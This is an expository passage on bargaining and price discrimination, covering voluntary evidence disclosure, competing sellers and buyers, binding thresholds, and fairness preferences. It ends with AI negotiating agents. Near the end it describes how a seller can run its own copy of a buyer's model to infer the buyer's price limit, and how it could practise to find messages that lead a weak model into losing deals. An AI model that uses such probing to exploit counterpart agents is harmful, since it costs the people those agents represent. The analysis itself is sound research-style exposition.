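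Suppose the seller assumes that any buyer who reveals nothing has a valuation of 1, and charges them 1. A buyer with a valuation of 0.6 gains nothing whether it stays silent and refuses that price or proves its valuation and pays 0.6, so it may as well prove it. If every buyer does the same, the seller never meets a silent buyer whose valuation contradicts its assumption. This is the equilibrium in which the seller takes the whole surplus.

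In another equilibrium, no buyer shows any evidence and the seller charges everyone 1/2. Buyers then do as well as they would if evidence did not exist, and the following argument shows that they can never do better:

1. Let s be the price for a buyer who shows nothing. Any buyer with a valuation above s stays silent, because proving its valuation would raise the price to v.
2. The silent buyers therefore include everyone with a valuation above s. Some buyers with lower valuations may also stay silent, but they don't buy.
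3. If s were below 1/2, the seller would earn s(1 − s), which is less than 1/4. It could earn 1/4 by raising the price to 1/2, since every buyer with a valuation above 1/2 is silent. So s cannot be below 1/2.

Buyers who prove their valuations gain nothing, and buyers who stay silent pay at least 1/2. Ali and colleagues prove a similar result for other distributions of valuations. Any buyer who pays less than their valuation still pays at least the price the seller would have charged without evidence.

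Even this limited protection disappears if hiding is slightly costly. Suppose a buyer must pay 0.01 to opt out of tracking, and the seller charges silent buyers 1/2. A buyer with a valuation of 0.505 would gain only 0.005 from the purchase, so it would rather let the seller track it. Once all buyers below 0.51 have done this, the seller can raise the price for silent buyers to 0.51. More buyers then stop hiding, and the price rises again. In the only equilibrium, every buyer reveals its valuation and gains nothing.

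### Proving only a range

Buyers can do better if they can prove something about their valuation without revealing it exactly. Suppose everyone with a valuation below 1/2 has a student card, and nobody else does. A buyer with a card must have a valuation between 0 and 1/2, so the seller's best price for that group is 1/4, by the same reasoning that gave 1/2 for the whole range. A buyer without a card must have a valuation above 1/2, and the best price for that group is still 1/2, because the seller already sells to all of them at that price.

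Students with valuations between 1/4 and 1/2 can now buy for less than their valuation, and nobody pays more than before. The buyer's expected gain rises from 1/8 to 5/32, and the seller's rises from 1/4 to 5/16. Buyers with valuations below 1/4 still go without the good.

With finer evidence, the buyers who are still priced out can separate themselves in the same way. Ali and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which each buyer proves only which group its valuation is in: the top half of the range, the next quarter, the next eighth, and so on. The seller's best price for each group is the lowest valuation in it. The gains below weight each group by its share of buyers.

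| Range the buyer proves | Share of buyers | Price | Contribution to buyer's expected gain | Contribution to seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/128 | 1/64 |
| All groups, continued without end | 1 | 1/3 on average | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each row adds a quarter as much to the gains as the row above it, so the buyer's total is 1/8 × 4/3, or 1/6. Every buyer with a positive valuation gets the good, and no surplus is lost.

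No buyer can do better by showing different evidence. A buyer with a valuation of 0.6 cannot prove that it belongs to a group that is charged less, and if it proved its exact valuation, it would pay 0.6 instead of 0.5. If it proved an unexpected range, such as 0.3 to 0.7, the seller would assume its valuation was 0.7 and charge that.

In many disclosure problems, such groups break up because the members who gain most from being told apart reveal themselves. Here those members would be the buyers with the lowest valuations, who want a lower price. But a buyer with a valuation of 1/2 pays 1/2 whether the seller knows its exact valuation or only that it lies between 1/2 and 1. That buyer has no reason to leave the group, so the buyers with higher valuations also pay only 1/2. With all-or-nothing evidence, a buyer that reveals anything must reveal its exact valuation, and it then pays that full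 amount.

Ali and colleagues also show that no equilibrium gives the buyer a higher expected gain than 1/6 in this example. Suppose the top group consists of valuations from λ to 1. The seller will charge them only λ if λ is at least 1/2, since otherwise a price of 1/2 would earn it more. The buyers below λ face the original problem again, with every number multiplied by λ. If A is the lowest possible average price, then

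A = (1 − λ)λ + λ × λA,

which gives A = λ/(1 + λ). This is lowest when λ is 1/2, and A is then 1/3. The average valuation is 1/2, so the buyer can expect to keep at most 1/6.

For other distributions, starting with the largest possible top group may not be best for buyers on average. Suppose a sixth of buyers have a valuation of 1, slightly more than a third have a valuation of 2/3, and the rest have a valuation of 1/3. If the top two groups are pooled, they pay 2/3 and the others pay 1/3, for an average of about 1/2. If the bottom two groups are pooled instead, they pay 1/3, and the average falls to about 4/9 even though the buyers with a valuation of 1 now pay 1.

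Partial evidence does not guarantee that buyers gain. The equilibrium in which every buyer reveals everything still exists, and no buyer can gain by revealing less if the seller assumes that buyer has the highest valuation the evidence allows. The benefit can also disappear if disclosure is even slightly burdensome. If showing a student card takes time or privacy worth 0.01, a student who would gain only 0.005 from the discount won't show it. The seller then raises the student price, more students stop showing their cards, and eventually the seller charges everyone 1/2. Ali and colleagues suggest that buyers may need an intermediary that discloses evidence for them at no cost.

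The evidence can be crude, however. Buyers gain as long as some of those with low valuations can prove something that buyers with high valuations cannot. Universities and governments already provide such evidence by issuing student and benefit cards. The seller may also have its own data, such as past purchases. Partial evidence can still help if the seller would otherwise price some buyers out.

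### When sellers compete

Buyers need less sophisticated evidence when sellers compete for them. Ali and colleagues model two sellers at opposite ends of a line, at −1 and 1, with a buyer equally likely to be anywhere between them. The buyer's position represents its taste, and its total cost of buying from a seller is the price plus the distance to that seller. A buyer at 0.8, for example, strongly prefers the seller on the right. The sellers have no costs, and the buyer always buys from one of them.

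If neither seller knows the buyer's position, both charge 2. A seller that cut its price would win over some buyers near the middle, but it would also have to charge the lower price to buyers who already prefer its product.

If both sellers know the buyer's position, the more distant one will cut its price to as low as 0 to win the sale. Buying from the left would then cost a buyer at 0.8 a total of 1.8. The right-hand seller is only 0.2 away, so it can charge 1.6. It can charge only 0.4 to a buyer at 0.2, who is nearly indifferent between the sellers. Revealing everything therefore lowers the price for every buyer except one at the end of the line.

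Buyers can do even better by revealing their position selectively. Suppose buyers who are more than 1/2 from the centre reveal their position to the distant seller but hide it from the nearer one. The distant seller still offers a price of 0. The nearer seller infers that a buyer who hides is close by and would pay it between 1 and 2 rather than buy from the distant seller. As with the buyers in the top half, its best price is 1, the bottom of this range.

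| What buyers reveal | Price for a buyer at 0.2 | Price for a buyer at 0.8 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Their position, to both sellers | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Their position, but strong preferences only to the distant seller | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 |

All-or-nothing evidence is enough for this, as long as the buyer can decide separately what to disclose to each seller. Which equilibrium is played also matters less than with a single seller, because buyers are better off than with no disclosure even in the equilibrium where they reveal everything.

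Buyers in this model reveal how much they prefer one product to the other. Their valuation is high enough that it never limits the price, though it would if the rival left the market.

Competition helps less if only some sellers have the data. A 2024 paper by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou found that consumers can be worse off when only some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cites the paper in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026).

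### When buyers compete

Disclosure can also harm other buyers. *Can Buyers Reveal for a Better Deal?* (Halpern, Kehne and Tucker-Foltz, 2021) considers two buyers who want the same good, each with a valuation equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller runs the auction that maximizes its expected revenue. If the buyers reveal nothing, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid or a minimum price of 1/2, whichever is higher. The buyers' combined expected gain is then 1/6.

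If both buyers use the halving scheme that is best for a single buyer, their combined gain falls to 23/147, or about 0.156, because a buyer who proves a low valuation changes how the seller treats the other buyer.

Suppose buyer A proves that its valuation is below 1/2, and buyer B proves that its own is above 1/2. The seller now earns most by selling to B only if B's valuation exceeds A's by more than 1/4. If A's valuation is 0.45 and B's is 0.6, A gets the good even though B values it more. If B's valuation is instead 0.9, B wins but pays 0.7, whereas it would have paid 0.5 if neither buyer had revealed anything.

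Halpern and colleagues found that the buyers' combined gain rises slightly, to 11/64 or about 0.172, if only one of them reveals which half its valuation is in, but the other buyer is worse off. They also proved, under a few further assumptions, that if the good always goes to the buyer who values it more, neither buyer gains anything. With a single buyer, by contrast, the good was always sold in the equilibrium that was best for the buyer. A similar conflict can arise with one buyer and several goods, where the buyer may do best in an equilibrium that leaves some goods unsold.

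These results limit how widely the favorable findings of Ali and colleagues apply. A student discount on software is close to their single-buyer model because the seller can copy the software for free. The model does not fit two bidders for the same house, where one bidder could lose out because the other has proved that it cannot afford much.

### A promise not to use the information

So far, the seller has used what it learns only to set the price. It may also need the information to work out which product the buyer wants. *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers* (Ichihashi, 2019) models a seller who has several products and can recommend one of them. Before learning how much they value each product, the buyer decides how much information the seller will get, as someone might accept cookies before browsing.

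Suppose there are two products that cost the seller nothing, and each is equally likely to be worth 60 or 100 to the buyer. The buyer can let the seller learn which one it would prefer, or reveal nothing:

- If the buyer reveals nothing, the recommended product is worth 100 to it half of the time. The seller can earn 60 for certain by charging 60, or 50 on average by charging 100. It charges 60, and the buyer gains 20 on average.
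- If the buyer reveals its preference, the recommended product is worth 100 unless both are worth only 60, so the chance is three-quarters. Charging 100 now earns the seller 75 on average. It does so, and the buyer gains nothing.

A buyer who expects the seller to set the price afterwards therefore reveals nothing, and the seller earns 60. If the seller instead promises to fix its price before the buyer reveals anything, revealing a preference improves the recommendation without raising the price, so the buyer reveals it. But the seller foresees this and fixes the price at 100, which earns it 75 on average. The promise appears to protect the buyer but leaves it with no gain, 20 less than it would get without the promise.

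Ichihashi proves that, in his model, such a promise never hurts the seller and never helps the buyer. He compares the outcome to a tragedy of the commons. If a seller charges all its customers the same price, no single customer can raise that price by revealing more. Each therefore reveals everything, and together they make it profitable for the seller to charge more. Customers might do better if a regulator limited how much sellers could learn.

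The promise is profitable because the seller needs the buyer's help to make a good recommendation. With a single product, the promise can hurt both sides. In the student card example, a seller who promised to ignore the cards would charge everyone 1/2, so its expected gain would fall from 5/16 to 1/4 and the buyer's from 5/32 to 1/8. A seller who already knew the buyer's valuation might prefer to base the price on it.

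The seller would gain even more from a stronger commitment. If the seller could commit to any rule linking prices to disclosures, it would set a prohibitively high price for any buyer who did not reveal everything. The buyer would then have to reveal everything to get the good, and Ichihashi notes that the seller could take the whole surplus. He excludes such rules from his model because he considers a simple promise not to base prices on personal data more practical.

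Ichihashi suggests that his result may explain why online sellers, when he was writing, seemed to make little use of personal data in setting prices. He quotes Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, who said in 2000 that the company would never test prices based on customer demographics. But Ichihashi acknowledges that sellers may simply have feared that customers would find personalised prices unfair.

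### Personalised pricing in practice

Real sellers have to estimate valuations from data. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2017) ran two field experiments with a large digital firm. They randomised prices in the first, trained a model of demand on the results, and tested its predictions in the second. They estimated that a better uniform price would raise the firm's profits by 55 per cent, and that personalised prices would raise them by a further 19 per cent. Compared with that uniform price, personalised prices reduced total consumer surplus by 23 per cent, although more than 60 per cent of customers paid less. The FTC wrote in August 2026 that the extent of personalised pricing was still not well understood. It has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances, but its proposed policy treats personalised pricing as likely to be unlawful if customers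 reasonably expect a common price and the seller does not tell them that it is using their data. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices. One of them was Walmart, whose chief executive had said the month before that it did not and would not use customers' willingness to pay to set prices (Los Angeles Times, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data...*, 2026).

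## What happens when both are known

When a seller knows both a buyer's threshold and its valuation, the results so far seem to conflict, because a binding threshold can leave the buyer most of the surplus and a known valuation can leave it none. Varying the two kinds of knowledge separately resolves this apparent conflict.

### Four combinations

Suppose again that the seller has no costs and that the buyer's valuation, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer may have committed to refusing any price above 0.1. The seller always knows whether the buyer has done so, but may not know v. The table gives the buyer's expected gain in each case.

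| | Seller does not know the valuation | Seller knows the valuation |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing binds the buyer** | 1/8 | 0 |
| **A binding threshold of 0.1** | 0.405 | 0.405 |

The top row repeats the monopoly results: the seller charges 1/2 if it doesn't know the valuation, and exactly v if it does.

In the bottom left cell, a price above 0.1 earns the seller nothing. A price p of up to 0.1 earns p(1 − p) on average, which rises with p over this range, so the seller posts 0.1. Nine in ten buyers have a valuation above 0.1 and gain 0.45 on average, so the buyer's expected gain is 0.9 × 0.45, or 0.405.

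In the bottom right cell, the seller still can't charge anyone more than 0.1. Knowing the valuation only lets it lower its price for buyers with valuations below 0.1, who would otherwise go without the good and now pay exactly what it is worth to them. These buyers gain nothing either way, so the buyer's expected gain is still 0.405. The seller's rises from 0.09 to 0.095. Without the threshold, knowing the valuation would have raised the seller's expected gain by 0.25.

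So a known valuation hurts only a buyer who is free to accept any price up to it. A buyer with a high threshold still has much of that freedom. If the buyer refuses only prices above 0.8, a seller who doesn't know the valuation charges 1/2 as before, and the buyer's expected gain is 1/8. A seller who does know it charges v or 0.8, whichever is lower, and that gain falls to 0.02. The threshold fully protects the buyer only if it is no higher than 1/2, the price the seller would have charged anyway.

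A buyer who can only choose what to prove about itself does worse than one with a low binding threshold. In the model of Ali and colleagues, proving a range gives the buyer an expected gain of at most 1/6. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a wider class of disclosure problems, in which a party who learns the other's type sets terms that leave the other no better off than walking away. In these problems, the party with private information would gain almost nothing by committing in advance to a disclosure rule, compared with the best equilibrium of voluntary disclosure. The buyer moves from the top row of the table to the bottom by committing to what it will accept rather than what it will disclose.

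### A threshold that depends on the valuation

Every buyer in the bottom row has the same threshold, so the threshold gives no information about the buyer's valuation. It does give information under a type-dependent strategy, in which the buyer's response depends on the buyer's type as well as the seller's offer.

Suppose the buyer is publicly bound to accept any price up to half its valuation and to refuse anything higher. If the seller doesn't know v, a price of p leads to a sale when v is at least 2p, which happens with probability 1 − 2p. The seller's expected gain is

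p(1 − 2p),

which is highest at a price of 1/4. Buyers with valuations above 1/2 then buy. Their average valuation is 3/4, so they gain 1/2 on average, and they make up half of all buyers. The buyer's expected gain is 1/4.

If the seller knows v, it charges v/2 and the buyer keeps v/2. The average valuation is 1/2, so the buyer's expected gain is again 1/4. The seller's expected gain doubles from 1/8 to 1/4 because it no longer loses any sales.

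The equal averages hide gains and losses for individual buyers. A buyer with a valuation of 1 keeps 0.75 if the seller doesn't know this and 0.5 if it does. A buyer with a valuation of 0.4 goes without the good in the first case and gains 0.2 in the second. These effects cancel only because the share is one half. With other shares, the buyer may prefer either to hide its valuation or to reveal it:

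| Highest price the buyer accepts | Expected gain, valuation unknown | Expected gain, valuation known |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the valuation | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Half the valuation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The whole valuation | 0.125 | 0 |

A buyer whose rule is to pay at most a tenth of its valuation is better off on average if the seller knows the valuation. The seller can then sell to buyers it would otherwise have priced out, and the rule limits what it can charge the rest.

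This protection lasts only as long as the rule binds. A seller who knows the rule and learns that a particular buyer's threshold is 0.3 can double it to find the buyer's valuation, 0.6. While the rule binds, this makes no difference, because 0.3 is still the most the seller can charge. But the rule may stop binding, for example, if a deadline passes or a third party releases the buyer from a bet. The seller can then charge 0.6.

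A public rule to split the surplus evenly has the same weakness. In the example with a cost of 40 and a valuation of 100, the rule gives a threshold of 70. The seller, knowing its own cost, can double 70 and subtract 40 to get the buyer's valuation of 100. If the buyer has to take the seller's word for the cost, the seller can also claim a cost of 60 and raise the threshold to 80.

A rule can reveal less about the buyer's valuation if it assigns the same threshold to many valuations. One way is to use the halving groups from the disclosure model, so that buyers with valuations between 1/2 and 1 accept up to 1/4, those between 1/4 and 1/2 accept up to 1/8, and so on. A seller who sees a threshold of 1/4 then learns only that the valuation is between 1/2 and 1, and if the rule stops binding, the seller's best price is 1/2. In the table below, the seller learns the buyer's individual threshold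 but has no other information about the buyer's valuation.

| Public rule | Buyer's expected gain while it binds | Buyer's expected gain if it then stops binding |
|---|---|---|
| Accept up to 0.1, whatever the valuation | 0.405 | 0.125 |
| Accept up to half the valuation | 0.25 | 0 |
| Accept up to half the lowest valuation in the group | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The flat threshold, which looks best while it binds, suits a buyer who knows that the seller has no costs. A buyer who is unsure of the seller's cost has a reason to vary its threshold with its valuation. In the earlier example, where the cost was equally likely to be 40 or 60, a buyer with a valuation of 100 did best with a threshold of 60. A buyer with a valuation of 70 prefers a threshold of 40, which gains it 15 on average instead of 10. A buyer with a valuation of 80 does equally well with either threshold. So a seller who sees a buyer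 choose 60 can infer that the buyer's valuation is at least 80, even though nobody announced a rule.

### A public bidding rule

A type-dependent strategy can also be useful because it leaves the other side uncertain. *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information* (Wang and Tang, 2018) studies a first-price auction, in which two bidders submit sealed bids and the higher bidder gets the good and pays his own bid. One bidder, the leader, makes a binding announcement of how much he will bid at each possible valuation. The other, the follower, knows this rule but not the leader's valuation.

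Both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without the announcement, each bidder bids half of his or her valuation in equilibrium and expects to gain 1/6, or about 0.167. In Wang and Tang's example, the leader instead announces that he will bid v²/2, which is less than half his valuation unless the valuation is 1. His expected gain follows in four steps:

1. A follower who bids t wins if v²/2 is no higher than t, since ties go to her. This happens with probability √(2t), as long as t is no more than 1/2.
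2. If the good is worth y to her, her expected gain is (y − t)√(2t). This is highest when t is y/3, so she bids a third of her valuation instead of half.
3. The leader wins if v²/2 is more than y/3. The chance of this is 3v²/2, until it reaches certainty at a valuation of about 0.82.
4. When he wins, he gains v − v²/2. Weighting this by his chance of winning and averaging over all his possible valuations gives 0.203.

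The follower bids less because she usually faces a weak bid, and the leader benefits when his valuation is high. At a valuation of 0.6, he bids 0.18 instead of 0.3 and wins almost as often, so his expected gain rises from 0.18 to about 0.23. At valuations below about 0.42, the commitment leaves him worse off, but his expected gain there would be small even without it.

The best announcement raises the leader's expected gain to 0.22. With it, he bids nothing when his valuation is below a certain level, and he may bid more than the good is worth to him when his valuation is very high. Wang and Tang interpret the low bids as a credible way to reduce competition and the overbids as a threat that drives the follower's bid down. In one of their examples, the leader gives up the auction 78 per cent of the time and overbids 4 per cent of the time, and his gains at middling valuations exceed his losses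 at low and high ones.

The paper compares the low bids to collusion, and the example with bids of v²/2 fits this description. The follower's expected gain also rises, from 0.167 to about 0.218, while the auctioneer's expected revenue falls from 0.333 to about 0.239.

The leader has to keep his valuation private for this to work. A follower who knew both the rule and the valuation could calculate the leader's bid and match it whenever the good was worth more to her. He would then win only against followers who valued the good at less than his bid, and his expected gain would fall to 0.075. If he expected her to know his valuation, his best bid without randomising would be half of it, for an expected gain of about 0.083, which is half of what he gets with no commitment.

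A seller who knows both a buyer's rule and its valuation can work out the buyer's threshold. If the threshold is binding, this isn't a problem for the buyer, who wants the seller to know it. In the auction, however, a rival who knows the leader's rule and valuation can work out the leader's bid, which the leader needs the rival to be unsure about.

The rule also has to bind the leader. If the follower bids a third of her valuation, a leader with a valuation of 0.6 would do better to bid 0.3 than the 0.18 he announced. A follower who expected him to bid 0.3 would have no reason to bid so little.

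### Behaving like a buyer with another valuation

A seller who has not seen a buyer's rule may try to learn it from the buyer's purchases. *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark* (Dawkins, Han and Xu, 2021) considers a buyer who exploits this by always buying as if it valued the goods differently. The goods are divisible, so the buyer's value function gives the worth of every quantity. The buyer chooses another function to imitate, the seller works out the best prices for that function, and the buyer then purchases what a buyer with that function would purchase at those prices.

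In one of their examples, x units are worth 64√x to the buyer and cost the seller x² to produce. The seller sets a single price per unit. Its best price against an honest buyer is 16, at which the buyer takes 4 units. The buyer then pays 64 for goods that are worth 128 to the buyer and cost the seller 16 to produce.

The buyer does better by acting as if each unit were worth 8 up to a total of 4 units, and further units were worth nothing. The seller then can't charge more than 8 and still sells 4 units:

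| | Price per unit | Units sold | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest buyer | 16 | 4 | 64 | 48 |
| Buyer who imitates another value function | 8 | 4 | 96 | 16 |

If the buyer pretended that each unit was worth only 7, the seller would supply only 3.5 units, because producing another half unit would cost more than the seller got for it. This rising cost protects part of the seller's gain. When each additional unit is cheaper to produce than the last, the buyer can choose a function that reduces the seller's gain to practically zero and keep the largest surplus the trade can generate. If production costs nothing, the buyer acts as if the goods were worthless. For a single good with a cost of 40, the buyer would likewise act as if the good were worth 40, the lowest threshold the seller would accept.

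The seller has few good countermeasures. More flexible pricing, such as quantity discounts, can only help against an honest buyer. But Dawkins and colleagues prove that with an imitating buyer, such discounts lead to the same outcome as a single price per unit. They also construct a case in which a moderately wider choice of price schedules lowers the seller's gain, and compare this to overfitting in machine learning: the more closely the prices fit the buyer's apparent preferences, the easier they can be to manipulate. The difficulty of the buyer's problem gives the seller some protection. With many goods, finding even a roughly optimal function to imitate is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The buyer also needs to know the seller's costs.

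Dawkins and colleagues argue that the buyer can commit in this way because the seller, with no prior knowledge of the buyer's valuation, can't distinguish it from a buyer who really has the imitated valuation. This explains why the seller can't detect the imitation, but not why the buyer would keep it up. Suppose the seller in the example tries a price of 12 per unit. To keep up the imitation, the buyer must take nothing, although it could gain about 85 by buying the seven or so units it really wants. Refusing makes sense if it secures a price of 8 on many later purchases. On the last purchase, refusing only loses the buyer money, so something else would have to hold the buyer to its commitment.

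Learning the buyer's true value function later helps the seller only if the buyer's commitment depended on the seller's ignorance. A buyer bound by a contract would still get a price of 8, but a buyer who was only hiding its valuation would not. Even a rough idea of likely valuations makes it harder for the buyer to imitate someone with a lower valuation. A seller who knows that valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has little reason to believe a buyer who acts as if the good were worthless. Dawkins and colleagues leave open how much such prior knowledge would help the seller.

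Other buyers may only be trying to hide their valuations. *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026) models a seller who infers valuations from how people behave toward one another, and buyers with high valuations who sometimes manipulate that behaviour. This may keep them in the left-hand column of the first table, but it does not move them into the bottom row.

### Tastes that act as commitments

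A strategy is harder to distinguish from a valuation when a buyer dislikes unfair treatment. This dislike is part of the buyer's payoffs and therefore of the buyer's type, so revealing it should count as revealing private information. But it affects the price in the same way as a binding threshold.

Four buyers face a seller whose cost is 40. The first values the good at 100 and has no commitments. The second also values the good at 100 but will lose 50 on a bet if it pays more than 50. The third values the good at 100 and has made no bet, but resents paying more than 50 as much as it would resent losing another 50. The fourth simply values the good at 50. The seller knows all of this.

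| Buyer | Gain from buying at 50 | Gain from buying at 80 | Highest price accepted | Gain at the price posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation of 100, no commitments | 50 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Valuation of 100, with a bet | 50 | −30 | 50 | 50 |
| Valuation of 100, with resentment | 50 | −30 | 50 | 50 |
| Valuation of 50 | 0 | −30 | 50 | 0 |

The seller sees the same reason for each of the last three buyers to refuse a price of 80, a loss of 30, and charges them all 50. The bet and the resentment make only high prices less attractive, while a low valuation makes every price less attractive, so the fourth buyer gains nothing even at 50.

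Calling 100 the resentful buyer's valuation is slightly imprecise, because she wouldn't pay this seller more than 50. She would pay up to 100 if nobody were to blame for the price. People do make this distinction. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) cites a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount in which rejection rates depended on whether a person or a computer had made the proposal, and later work by Falk and colleagues in which rejections depended on the proposer's other options.

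A resentful buyer refuses a high price because she prefers to, so her refusal needs no enforcement. Her taste costs her money, however, which leaves open why anyone would have it. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*, answer this with a model in which people act rationally on their preferences, and preferences spread or die out according to how much money the people who hold them earn. A proposer divides 2 units and can offer either an even split or a very small amount, ε. Selfish responders accept both offers, but resentful ones would rather reject ε than receive it.

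If proposers can recognise resentful responders, they offer them an even split, so these responders gain more from their resentment than they lose by it. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari assumed that proposers can do this when they introduced the approach in 1992. Huck and Oechssler doubted that proposers usually can, because every responder has an incentive to appear resentful. In their own model, proposers know only how many people of each kind there are.

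The taste can still spread in a small group, because a rejection costs the proposer far more than the responder. Suppose everyone plays everyone else once in each role, and all proposers make the small offer. A resentful player loses ε against each of the other N − 1 players. But a selfish player has one fewer selfish responder to exploit, since he can't play against himself, and this costs him 2 − ε. The resentful player therefore earns more if

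ε(N − 1) < 2 − ε,

which simplifies to N < 2/ε. If the small offer is 0.1, resentment spreads in groups of fewer than 20. Once enough players are resentful, proposers switch to even splits and nobody has to reject anything. In larger groups, selfish and fair behaviour can both persist.

This result depends on relative success within a group, so it is less relevant to a market with thousands of strangers. But it shows that a taste can lead to fair offers even if nobody can tell who has it, as long as proposers know that it is common.

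*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) simulates evolution acting directly on strategies. Each player has a usual offer and a rejection threshold, and more successful players leave more offspring. If proposers know nothing about past games, offers and thresholds both fall close to zero. In another version, some players learn of each accepted offer. A proposer who knows that a responder once accepted less than the usual offer gives that responder only the lower amount. Accepting a low offer therefore leads to more low offers, and rejecting one protects the responder's reputation. As more players learn of each accepted offer, offers and thresholds rise to about half of the sum.

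Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which a player keeps at least as much when proposing as the minimum they demand when responding. They note that without this restriction, a proposer who knew the responder's threshold exactly would have to offer almost the whole sum, because the responder would in effect be making the offer. The same reversal let a buyer with a public threshold of 40 take the whole surplus of 60.

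Akdeniz and van Veelen removed the restriction and gave proposers a fixed chance of seeing a responder's threshold. When proposers always saw the threshold, the roles reversed as predicted. But a modest chance of seeing it was enough to raise both thresholds and offers, even offers from proposers who had not seen one. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that real responders could usually get more than half, because the ultimatum game makes it easier for proposers to commit.

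They also looked for signs of this mechanism in data from earlier experiments. If rejecting offers had only ever harmed people, and they did it only because of noise, a threshold of zero should be the most common and higher thresholds progressively rarer. In the pooled data, more people had thresholds between a quarter and half of the sum than below a quarter. This rules out explanations based on selfishness and noise alone. It fits the idea that being ready to reject offers once brought people better ones, although other explanations in which rejection has some benefit could fit too.

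### What the seller expects the buyer to accept

In all these cases, the seller sets its price by what it expects the buyer to accept, and the reason for the buyer's limit matters only as evidence of that. Let b be the highest price the buyer will accept. A seller with no costs chooses the price p that maximises

p × (the probability that b is at least p).

The valuation v does not appear in this expression and affects the price only through the seller's beliefs about b. For a buyer without commitments, b equals v. With a binding threshold T, b is the lower of v and T. Under the half-valuation rule, b is v/2. For a resentful buyer, b is the price at which her resentment outweighs her gain.

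This also explains who wants to reveal their strategy or valuation. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that responders with high minimum demands want proposers to know those demands, while responders with below-average demands would rather hide them. Buyers have similar incentives. Showing a student card lowers the seller's estimate of b, while a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 would raise the estimate by revealing that valuation. The effect of a disclosure on the price therefore depends more on which way it moves the seller's estimate than on whether it concerns a strategy or a valuation.

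But the buyer's gain, v − b, still depends on the valuation as well as the strategy. At the same price of 50, a buyer with a valuation of 100 gained 50 and one with a valuation of 50 gained nothing.

A seller who knows both v and b also knows how much it could gain by removing the commitment. If a buyer with a binding threshold of 50 values the good at 100, the seller could charge up to 50 more by getting the buyer released, and would pay a third party up to that amount to arrange it. If the buyer values the good at only 50, the seller would gain nothing. A buyer whose commitment might be undone therefore has a reason to keep its valuation private even while the commitment holds.

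## What a public AI policy lets a counterpart work out

A buyer's valuation is harder to keep private when the buyer's agent runs on a model that the seller can also run. The seller can estimate the valuation by trying different values in its own copy of the model and seeing which ones produce the offers it has received.

### The layers of an agent's policy

Four layers together determine an AI agent's next offer:

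| Layer | What it contains | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that turn an input into a response | Anyone, if the developer has released them; otherwise only the developer, though others can often pay to use the model |
| Deployer's instructions | Standing orders from the firm that runs the agent, such as "start low and stay polite" | The deployer, unless it publishes or leaks them |
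| Principal's limit and wishes | The most the agent may pay, and perhaps how soon the principal needs the good | The principal and the deployer |
| Conversation | The offers and messages so far | Both sides |

A firm that runs its own purchasing agent is both deployer and principal, and may write its limit into the same document as its standing instructions. Language models' responses are also usually partly random, so the same four layers can produce an offer of 60 one time and 50 another.

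An agent's weights and instructions both affect the price it negotiates. Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine language models. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. When the same model played both sides under common instructions, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. A buyer's high share can come from a weak seller as well as a strong buyer, and Qwen's most capable model kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models.

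Each agent's instructions, which stated how patient both sides were, mattered even more. These patience figures explained 90 per cent of the variation in the division of surplus that the experimental design produced. A seller who knows which model a buyer uses therefore knows something about how the buyer will bargain, but could misjudge it badly without seeing the instructions.

### Why public weights do not reveal the limit

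With public weights, a seller can find out how the agent would respond under any limit. These responses form a type-dependent strategy, like the public rule of paying up to half the valuation. Knowing the strategy doesn't reveal which limit the principal has set.

Even the strategy takes some work to discover, because nobody can read it off the weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes neural policies as long lists of parameters that other agents cannot interpret, and proposes that agents write their policies as source code and use language models to interpret it. Even then, no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. A seller who only wants to predict a few responses can run the model and watch, and doesn't need the weights if the developer sells access to the same model.

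Sometimes, though, the public layers contain the limit. A deployer might publish its agent's instructions to reassure the people it deals with, and those instructions might include "never pay more than 80". The seller then knows the agent's limit without inferring it.

A default can have the same effect. If a principal tells an agent to buy a used bicycle but gives no price limit, the model may use its own ceiling, such as a typical market price. A seller can run the model without a limit and raise the price until it refuses. If it refuses anything above 90, every principal who leaves out the limit has a threshold of 90. A principal who values the bicycle at 120 benefits, because the seller can't charge more than 90. A principal who values it at 70 could pay 90 and lose 20.

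Some models accept losing deals even when they have the relevant figures. In Liang and Xu's experiment, agents built on the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the most capable models. A counterpart with a copy of a weak model could practise until it found messages that lead to such mistakes.

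### Inferring a limit by running the model

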